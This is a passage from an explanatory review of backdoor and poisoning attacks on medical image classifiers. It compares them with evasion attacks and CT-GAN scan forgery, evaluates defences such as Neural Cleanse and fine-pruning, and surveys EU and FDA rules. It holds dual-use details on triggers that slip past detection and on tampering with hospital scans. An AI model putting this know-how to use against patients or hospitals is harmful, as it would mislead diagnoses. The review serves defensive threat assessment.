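*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a public CLIP model to estimate how probable each training label is. A very improbable label suggests that someone changed it. To find poisoned images with correct labels, the method looks for images that the suspect network learned unusually easily. It then retrains the network to keep what it learned from the images that look clean and to forget the rest. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, this defence left an average attack success rate of 0.2% across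 eleven attacks, compared with 20% to 46% for eight other defences. A hospital might use a medical foundation model in place of CLIP, though one that often misclassifies X-rays would also rate many correct labels as improbable.

### Checking a model without its training data

A hospital that buys or downloads a classifier usually doesn't get the training images. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, proposed a check that needs only the model and some clean images. It treats every diagnosis in turn as a possible target class t and searches for the smallest patch that sends all the images there. With the mask formula from earlier, the search minimises

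Σ ℓ(f(x(1 − m) + k·m), t) + λ‖m‖₁

over the pattern k and the mask m, where ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. An attacker's trigger gives the model a short cut to the target class, so the patch for that class should be unusually small.

To decide what counts as unusual, the method takes the median patch size, then the median distance from it (the MAD), and computes

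index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

Suppose the patch sizes for a classifier's five diagnoses are 10, 80, 90, 100 and 110. The median is 90, the distances from it are 80, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 10. The smallest patch has an index of 80/(1.4826 × 10) = 5.4. The method flags small patches with an index above 2, so it reports a backdoor and identifies this patch's diagnosis as the target class.

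In tests of Neural Cleanse on digits, traffic signs and faces, all six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models stayed below 2. The patches it recovered for the simple square triggers appeared in the right place and looked similar to the originals. In a model that recognises 1,283 people, however, it flagged 23 classes that were not targets as well as the true target.

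Many medical classifiers choose between only two diagnoses, and Neural Cleanse cannot work on them. With patch sizes t₁ and t₂, the median is halfway between them, so both distances from it, and therefore the MAD, equal half the gap. The index is then 1/1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the sizes are. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) proves this and concludes that Neural Cleanse would pass every two-class model as clean. The method is hardly more reliable with three classes, as in COVID-Net. A clean model with patch sizes of 50, 80 and 85 would have an index of about 4 and cause a false alarm. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, replace the comparison between classes with a measure of how often a pattern found for one image also works on another.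 They report that this detects backdoors in two-class models with a single fixed threshold.

Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger is a small patch, so its search can miss a faint pattern spread over the whole image, as *Checkerboard* found. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) reports that Neural Cleanse fails when the trigger affects only one original class. An attacker who wants melanomas classified as harmless moles, and nothing else changed, would want this kind of trigger.

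Neural Cleanse's search for a trigger can succeed on a clean model too, because it resembles the search for a universal perturbation. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows Neural Cleanse finding highly effective "triggers" for classes nobody had attacked. Medical models may be prone to this. Small universal perturbations steer a clean COVID-Net toward COVID-19, so a search for an easy target class might well single out that diagnosis.

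A hospital can also screen patients' images for triggers while the classifier is in use. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) describes STRIP, which blends each incoming image with several random clean ones and checks how much the classifier's predictions vary. Predictions for an ordinary image vary because blending obscures its content. If they hardly change, a trigger may be controlling them. Like the saliency maps discussed earlier, this check can help only once an attacker has used the trigger.

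### Removing a backdoor

If a hospital suspects a backdoor, the safest repair is to train a new model on data it trusts. If it lacks enough data for that, the simplest repair is to fine-tune the old model on clean images. Truong and colleagues did this for three network designs on flower photographs and CIFAR-10. A few epochs made most of the backdoors ineffective without reducing accuracy, but NasNet still responded to a square trigger almost 20% of the time. The targeted COVID-Net backdoors were more persistent, so fine-tuning on clean images is worth doing but does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

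Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, on the assumption that they serve the trigger. It would work perfectly on the toy pneumonia classifier, where the input s is zero on every clean X-ray, so deleting it has no effect on clean images. Liu and colleagues' fine-pruning method adds fine-tuning on clean data after pruning, to reach backdoors that share neurons with ordinary diagnosis. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022), fine-pruning lowered the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 only from 97% to 79%, and a plain 3 × 3 patch still worked 99.9% of the time. Another repair, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the model to guide the original, lowered the average to 8% but reduced clean accuracy from 94% to 88%. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) notes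 that methods that try to remove a backdoor without first checking for one often make the model less accurate.

Knowing the trigger makes repair much easier. In the toy classifier, clean images leave the stamp's weight v unchanged, but a stamped pneumonia X-ray with its correct label gives a gradient of 0.95, so each training step on it lowers v. Neural Cleanse can supply an approximate trigger. When Weng and colleagues repaired ordinarily trained networks this way, the success rate of a small sticker fell from 100% to 0.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 98% to 2% on ImageNet. A more complex watermark still worked about 40% of the time on both, because Neural Cleanse could not reconstruct it well. The DePLe repair for prompts, described earlier, also gave uneven results.

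### How adversarial training can help a backdoor

A developer who worries mainly about evasion might use adversarial training on data that someone has poisoned. Weng and colleagues tested this combination, using PGD for the adversarial training. They poisoned 5% of the training examples by adding a small sticker to images of the target class, and they left the labels correct.

| Dataset | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
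|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

The rate on CIFAR-10 still rose from 15% to 89% when only 1% of the examples were poisoned. It also rose with other triggers and with a training method that gives mathematical guarantees against small changes.

The linear X-ray classifier suggests why. Adversarial training makes the classifier stop using features that change a pixel by less than ε and rely on those that change it by more. A stamp that turns a black pixel white changes it by 1, which is 255 times ε when ε is one grey level. The attacker simulated during training can hardly weaken the stamp, so it is among the most reliable predictors of the label. Weng and colleagues give a similar explanation and support it with saliency maps.

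The paper's title describes a general trade-off between robustness to evasion attacks and robustness to backdoor attacks, which is more than the experiments show. NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, suggested more narrowly in its meta-review that adversarially trained models rely on different features and so tend to pick up triggers on correctly labelled images. Backdoors planted with relabelled images already work nearly every time, so adversarial training can do little to make them more effective.

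Adversarial training can also block a trigger. Tran and colleagues point out that a model that withstands every change up to ε also withstands any trigger smaller than ε. However, covering even a one-pixel trigger would require a very large ε. In an experiment by Manoj and Blum, a backdoor that always worked after ordinary training worked at most 5% of the time after adversarial training, with little loss of accuracy.

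Gao and colleagues partly reconciled these results by varying the kind and size of change used in training. When they put a patch on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, training against larger pixel changes at first made the backdoor stronger, as Weng and colleagues had found. At ε = 12/255 the backdoor worked 100% of the time. At 16/255 its success rate fell almost to zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. The linear classifier does not explain this sudden fall, because the patch still changes its pixels by far more than ε.

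Training against small shifts in pixel positions worked better on patches. It cut the attack success rate to 3% with a clean accuracy of 84%, probably because the shifts distort the patch. It did little against a picture blended over the whole image, but ordinary adversarial training at 4/255 cut that attack's success rate from 98% to 5%. A developer doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined the two methods. This cut the average success rate over seven attacks from 97% to 2%, but lowered clean accuracy by 13 percentage points. A hospital would have to weigh the extra daily misdiagnoses against the risk of an attack that may never happen.

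Adversarial training gives some protection against patterns that act as triggers even though nobody planted them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched five adversarially trained ImageNet networks for such patterns. Those trained against small changes still had patterns that worked more than 70% of the time. Training against much larger changes removed them but noticeably reduced accuracy.

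The choice of training method also affects the search for poisoned data. In Weng and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, with 1% of the examples poisoned, 85% of the images that the spectral method removed from an ordinarily trained network's data were poisoned, compared with 13% for an adversarially trained network. For clustering, the figure fell from 100% to 10%. Repair with Neural Cleanse became more effective, and the complex watermark that had survived 40% of the time now worked on only 1% to 4% of images. In both comparisons, however, the labels also differed, because the poisoned images were relabelled for the ordinary networks and correctly labelled for the adversarially trained ones. The hidden-trigger experiments showed that correct labels alone can defeat the spectral method, so adversarial training may be only partly responsible for the drop. Niu and colleagues' successful repair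 by adversarial fine-tuning suggests that timing matters too. They applied it after the backdoor was in place and used clean images, so the training reinforced no trigger.

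## Are backdoors a distinct threat to medical imaging?

The argument that hospitals should worry about backdoors separately from evasion attacks has five premises:

1. Developers build medical classifiers from data and models that other people made.
2. Ordinary validation cannot rule out a backdoor.
3. Someone would gain from a misdiagnosis they could control.
4. That person can get a trigger into a patient's scan.
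5. Defences against evasion attacks do not stop backdoors.

If all five premises hold, a hospital that has dealt with evasion attacks is still unprotected against backdoor attacks. The premise about getting the trigger into a scan is the weakest, because someone who can alter a scan may have easier ways to falsify the diagnosis.

### Borrowed data and models

Developers rely heavily on other people's work. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues noted that nearly all of the most successful published methods in medical computer vision were fine-tuned versions of a few ImageNet networks. A large company could avoid some of the risk by buying scans from hospitals it knows, employing its own specialists to label them and training the network from scratch. It would then have to trust fewer people, but hospital staff would still handle the scans first, and the specialists could still write false labels.

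This reliance on borrowed models exposes hospitals to evasion attacks as well as backdoors, because attackers can more easily build a good surrogate for a model that started from a public network.

Hospitals replace software slowly, which favours the backdoor attacker. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of disease codes. In 2013, most US hospitals still used a coding system from 1978, although its successor came out in 1990. An attacker who poisons a training set keeps the benefit until the hospital switches to a clean model, which may take years.

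### What validation leaves open

Accuracy tests on clean images reveal little about either backdoors or evasion attacks. However, a tester who has the model can run PGD on it and measure how far the accuracy falls, because this evasion attack doesn't depend on a secret. The tester would need the trigger to measure a backdoor in the same way.

Trying every possible trigger is practical only for the simplest kinds. A 3 × 3 patch fits in 49,284 places on a 224 × 224 image. If each pixel in the patch is either black or white, there are 512 patterns and about 25 million combinations of pattern and place. A computer making 1,000 predictions a second could try them all on one X-ray in seven hours. With 256 grey levels, there are about 5 × 10²¹ patterns, far too many to try. Neural Cleanse uses gradients to search for triggers, but it misses many of them and cannot flag a two-class model.

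A backdoored classifier can pass an ordinary test on clean images if the attacker poisons little of the training data, but heavier poisoning may lower its accuracy enough to fail. In the X-ray experiment in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, classifiers averaged 87% accuracy on clean images without poisoning and 76% with a poisoning rate of 10%, though the results at 10% varied widely between runs. With a rate of 1%, accuracy was still 87%, and the trigger worked 99% of the time.

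### Who would gain from a false diagnosis

The best-known account of why someone would attack medical AI concerns evasion attacks. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019) that the money and competing interests in health care make medical AI a likely early target. Harvard Law School's summary quotes them as saying that people may influence the system in "sometimes ethically ambiguous ways".

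The 2018 paper by Finlayson and colleagues describes motives for attacking medical image classifiers. Many US doctors earn a fee for each procedure, and one study estimated that medical fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011. A Florida dermatologist was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If insurers required a classifier to confirm each diagnosis, such a doctor would want to control its output. An insurer could have the opposite motive, because if it had to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirmed diabetic retinopathy, it could save money by altering images of mild cases.

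More money is at stake in drug trials. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that the median revenue from a cancer drug is as high as $1.67 billion four years after approval. Researchers often judge such drugs by the size of tumours on CT scans. If the FDA required software to measure the tumours, a company could alter the scans to make its drug look effective, and outsiders who inspected the images would see nothing wrong.

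A trial that compares two groups would make this fraud harder, whichever attack the company used. Altering every scan would shrink the measured tumours in both groups, so the company would need to know which patients received the drug, which a blinded trial conceals. In a trial without a comparison group, the company could put a trigger on every follow-up scan.

However, there are easier ways to commit fraud that don't require poisoned training data. In the 2019 *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson called the imaging attacks hypothetical because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers for approvals. Doctors could already raise their payments by trying different combinations of billing codes. If a classifier checked their images, they could submit the most favourable of several photographs, or rotate and rescale one until the classifier gave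 the answer they wanted.

Sending in another patient's image would also be simpler than adding adversarial noise. Finlayson replies that many doctors would hesitate to submit an obvious fake but would feel comfortable with subtler manipulation. This is a guess about doctors' consciences, and it does not fit the person who plants a backdoor. Relabelling melanomas as harmless moles in a training set is plainly dishonest, and the fraudster must do it long before the first payment, while guessing which classifier the insurer will adopt. Finlayson's reply might fit an accomplice who only draws an ink dot beside a mole.

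A backdoor makes more financial sense for repeated fraud. A dermatologist with 3,000 false claims would have to alter 3,000 image files to use evasion attacks. With a backdoor that responds to a physical trigger, the dermatologist would need 3,000 ink dots but no altered files. For a single claim, planting a backdoor would rarely be worth the work.

Not all motives involve billing. Levy and colleagues suggest that a patient might exaggerate an injury to get treatment sooner, or that a criminal might alter an unknown number of scans and demand a ransom to identify them. Finlayson doubts that many people would attack diagnostic software to hurt patients. He notes that researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, but few people seemed motivated to do it.

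The motive for medical fraud is well established, but there is little evidence that fraudsters would target image classifiers, and even less that they would use backdoors to do it.

### Editing the disease itself

A technician who pastes a trigger into a scan changes only the classifier's output. Adding or removing signs of disease in the scan would also deceive the radiologist, and it would work without a backdoor. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed that software can make such edits automatically in CT scans of the lungs.

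Their method uses generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. This competition makes the fakes more realistic. The researchers trained one GAN to add cancer, using 169 lung nodules that they flipped, shifted and rotated to make 11,323 examples. They trained another to remove cancer, using tiny harmless nodules. Training each GAN took 26 hours on a single graphics card.

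The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks its centre and uses the GAN to fill the gap to match its surroundings. It then adds noise like the scanner's and pastes the cube back. Malware can run the whole process, so the attacker doesn't need an artist or an internet connection to the hospital's archive.

Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that any had been altered. Cancer had been added to 30 and removed from 30, and the other 20 were genuine. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of the scans with tumours removed. A lung cancer classifier that had won a $1 million competition diagnosed cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 with tumours removed.

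In a second test with 20 scans, the radiologists were warned that some were fake, but the fakes still usually deceived them. The paper gives two sets of figures. Added cancers deceived them 60% or 70% of the time, and removals 87% or 90%. These rates are rough because the test had only five scans of each kind.

Crude forgeries failed to fool a radiologist who knew about the tampering. Software had pasted ready-made tumours from other scans into ten healthy ones, and the radiologist recognised all ten fakes but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had the wrong noise pattern.

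Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could reach the scans. In a covert security test at a working hospital, they connected a device to a CT scanner's network link, then intercepted and altered its images. This supports the claim that an attacker could insert a digital trigger, but the same access would also let them forge signs of disease. Forgery is usually the better choice for such an attacker because it requires no access to the training data and also deceives the person reading the scan.

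### What a fixed trigger still offers

One argument that backdoors are a distinct threat is that an attacker needs no access to the model and no computation when using a trigger. This is a real advantage over FGSM and PGD, and it has good experimental support, since the same small square activated backdoors in many different X-rays and skin images. The advantage is smaller if an evasion attacker can buy the AI product and extract the model from it, as Levy and colleagues suggest.

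The reply does not answer the objection about forgery. CT-GAN doesn't need access to the classifier either, and once trained it alters a scan in milliseconds. A trigger is simpler to use, since an accomplice could paste in a white square with basic image-editing software, but malware can make forgery just as easy for the person who runs it.

Some evasion attacks also use a fixed pattern, such as the adversarial patches described earlier. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an eye doctor could stick such a patch on a camera lens so that the classifier would find disease in every photograph. The doctor would not have to edit any files, but the researchers tested their patches only digitally.

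The researchers' patches were much larger than a typical trigger. If their scale setting of 0.4 is a fraction of the image's width, a square patch would cover 16% of the image, compared with 0.02% for a 3 × 3 pixel trigger on a 224 × 224 image. A backdoor therefore allows a much less conspicuous pattern, but these patches also work without computation for each patient.

### When the patient carries the trigger

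A stronger reply is that the trigger could be a characteristic of the patient, such as an unusual implant or membership of a demographic group. Unlike a forger, who has to alter every scan, the attacker would then not need to touch the scan, so neither file signatures nor a search for pasted patterns would reveal the attack.

The evidence for this reply is mostly indirect. Networks can learn which hospital an X-ray came from, so they could plausibly learn to recognise an implant too. Abtahi and colleagues describe demographic attacks, but these are hypothetical, and they may assume too few poisoned images for a common characteristic to work as a trigger.

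Using a patient characteristic as the trigger also weakens the claim that validation cannot reveal the backdoor. Suppose a classifier normally detects 90% of pneumonia cases, and an attacker makes it miss every case in a group that accounts for 10% of them. Overall detection falls to 81%, and a developer who tests that group separately will find a detection rate of zero. The attacker could aim for a smaller effect. Abtahi and colleagues warn that such errors might resemble familiar health disparities and cause no alarm, but testing the group separately would still show the gap.

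A backdoor triggered by a rare characteristic is harder to notice in testing. If one patient in 1,000 has a certain implant, a test set of 420 patients has a 66% chance of including no one with the implant. But the backdoor would affect only one patient in 1,000, and the attacker needs training images that show the implant. Such a backdoor could suit an attack on one known person, but would be of little use to a dermatologist who wants to falsify thousands of claims.

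A physical trigger such as an ink dot lets the attacker choose the patient and requires no file tampering, because the scanner or camera records the mark. Ordinary test images need not contain it. Physical triggers are a promising reply to the forgery objection, but they remain unproven because they have not been tested on real patients.

The table compares what each method requires.

| Method | Preparation | Editing the patient's file | What a radiologist or other doctor would see |
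|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery with CT-GAN | Train GANs on example scans | Yes | False disease, or no sign of the real disease |
| FGSM or PGD | Obtain the model or train a surrogate | Yes | The true condition |
| Adversarial patch on a lens | Optimise the patch on the model or a surrogate | No | The true condition and a large patch |
| Digital trigger | Plant a backdoor | Yes | The true condition and perhaps a small mark |
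| Physical trigger | Plant a backdoor | No | The true condition and an object or mark |
| Patient characteristic | Plant a backdoor | No | The true condition |

### The radiologist who also reads the scan

A radiologist who reads the scan independently is a good defence against a backdoor, because a trigger leaves the disease visible. In the CT-GAN experiment, the radiologists found cancer in 29 of 30 readings of the genuine scans that contained it. If a trigger had made the classifier miss those cancers, independent reading would have caught nearly all of them. Adversarial noise also leaves the disease visible, so independent reading protects against both kinds of attack on the classifier, but it gives little protection against forgery.

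Those radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan, and the real tumours were at least 10 millimetres across. A radiologist with less time might rely more on the classifier. Suppose a trigger makes the classifier label scans from 100 patients with cancer as "no cancer". If the radiologist corrects 90 of those labels, ten patients still go without a diagnosis. In the medical backdoor experiments described above, radiologists did not see triggered scans together with the backdoored classifier's answers, so the experiments did not measure how often this would happen.

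Human review is also less reliable in borderline cases, where a false "no pneumonia" may look like a reasonable second opinion. Backdoor and evasion attackers could both choose such cases.

In some uses, the software's answer takes effect before a radiologist or other specialist reads the image. In April 2018, the FDA authorised the first image-based diagnostic AI that works without a clinician's interpretation, a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. An insurer's automatic check or software that measures tumours for a trial could work the same way. A classifier that decides which scans a radiologist reads first also takes effect before anyone looks, because a false "normal" can delay an urgent case.

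The amount of protection therefore depends on how the classifier is used. Backdoors and evasion attacks are most dangerous when no one checks the classifier's answer, but forgery remains dangerous even when a radiologist checks every scan.

### Whether defences against evasion are enough

The final premise holds for defences built into the classifier, because adversarial training and detectors of adversarial noise do not reliably stop backdoors. It is weaker for defences that protect the image, since a digital signature reveals a pasted trigger as readily as it reveals adversarial noise.

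In 2019, hospitals made little use of this protection. Mirsky and colleagues found that some suppliers of medical image archives offered signatures, but the researchers had never seen an archive use them. A supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them that its hospitals did not encrypt scans inside their archive networks because doing so was "not common practice".

Finlayson and colleagues proposed having a third party process images so that doctors and insurers could not alter them. This would help against evasion attacks, but it could make a backdoor more valuable to an attacker, because if many hospitals sent their images to the same laboratory, one poisoned model could affect them all.

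Defences against backdoors need to compare models as well as protect images. Abtahi and colleagues propose running the current classifier beside earlier versions and other vendors' models, and asking radiologists to review cases where they disagree. A trigger that affects only one vendor's classifier would cause such a disagreement. However, earlier versions might have learned the same backdoor if their developer trained them on the same poisoned archive. Nobody has validated this system or assessed its cost.

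### The incident record

No well-known clinical incident involves a backdoor in a medical image classifier. Abtahi and colleagues describe their scenarios as "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". The Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, wrote in 2019 that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild".

Attackers break into hospital systems. According to Levy and colleagues, more than 500 healthcare organisations reported breaches in 2019, affecting 23.5 million people. In a quick search, Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 medical image servers exposed to the internet. Outsiders could therefore reach patients' images, which matters for forgery, evasion and digital triggers alike, but these figures are not evidence that anyone has altered a training set.

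The absence of known backdoor attacks on medical imaging is some evidence that they are rare, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for ransomware, whose victims receive a demand for money. A hospital might treat the few extra misdiagnoses that a trigger causes as ordinary errors and never look for a common pattern.

### How law and official guidance treat the two attacks

EU law lists the attacks separately. Article 15(5) of the AI Act, available on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against data poisoning, "model poisoning" of pretrained components, and adversarial examples or "model evasion".

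The article does not use the word "backdoor". A backdoor planted through training images would count as data poisoning, and one in a downloaded model as model poisoning. Its reference to unauthorised third parties fits less well when a dishonest company plants the backdoor in a classifier it trains and sells itself.

These rules will cover most AI medical devices but do not apply to them yet. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a medical device is high-risk under the Act if an outside body must assess its conformity and it either is an AI system or contains AI as a safety component. Lawmakers rejected a proposal to move medical devices out of the main high-risk regime, but postponed the rules for such products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

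According to Cuatrecasas, a manufacturer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without new obligations as long as its design does not change significantly. A classifier that already had a backdoor could therefore stay on the market without the new checks. The European Commission has also proposed revising medical device law to limit how far the AI Act applies to these products.

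In the United States, the most specific FDA text is a draft. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* dates it to 7 January 2025 and reports that it defines data poisoning as deliberately injecting inauthentic or maliciously modified data. Faegre Drinker, another law firm, lists seven AI risks that the draft asks manufacturers of internet-capable devices to address, with data poisoning and model evasion as separate items. The other five are model theft, data leakage, overfitting, bias and declining performance.

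The draft does not bind manufacturers. In April 2026 the head of the FDA's device centre said the agency still planned a final version, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA put it on the lower-priority "B-list" of planned guidance, but later announced that AI guidance would be a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The security firm Blue Goat Cyber still called it a draft in an explainer the firm reviewed on 22 October 2026.

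The FDA's final guidance on general device security, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), covers secure design, labelling and the documents that manufacturers should submit before a device goes on sale. NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) reports that the February 2026 edition added no new technical requirements and mainly aligned the guidance with new quality-management rules.

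In guidance from November 2025, the cybersecurity working group of the US Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of more than 400 healthcare organisations, named model poisoning, data corruption and adversarial attacks as threats to AI-enabled medical devices. According to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, the group called for secure design and dedicated incident response plans. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to make cybersecurity tools easier to obtain for operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, but does not mention data poisoning or model manipulation.
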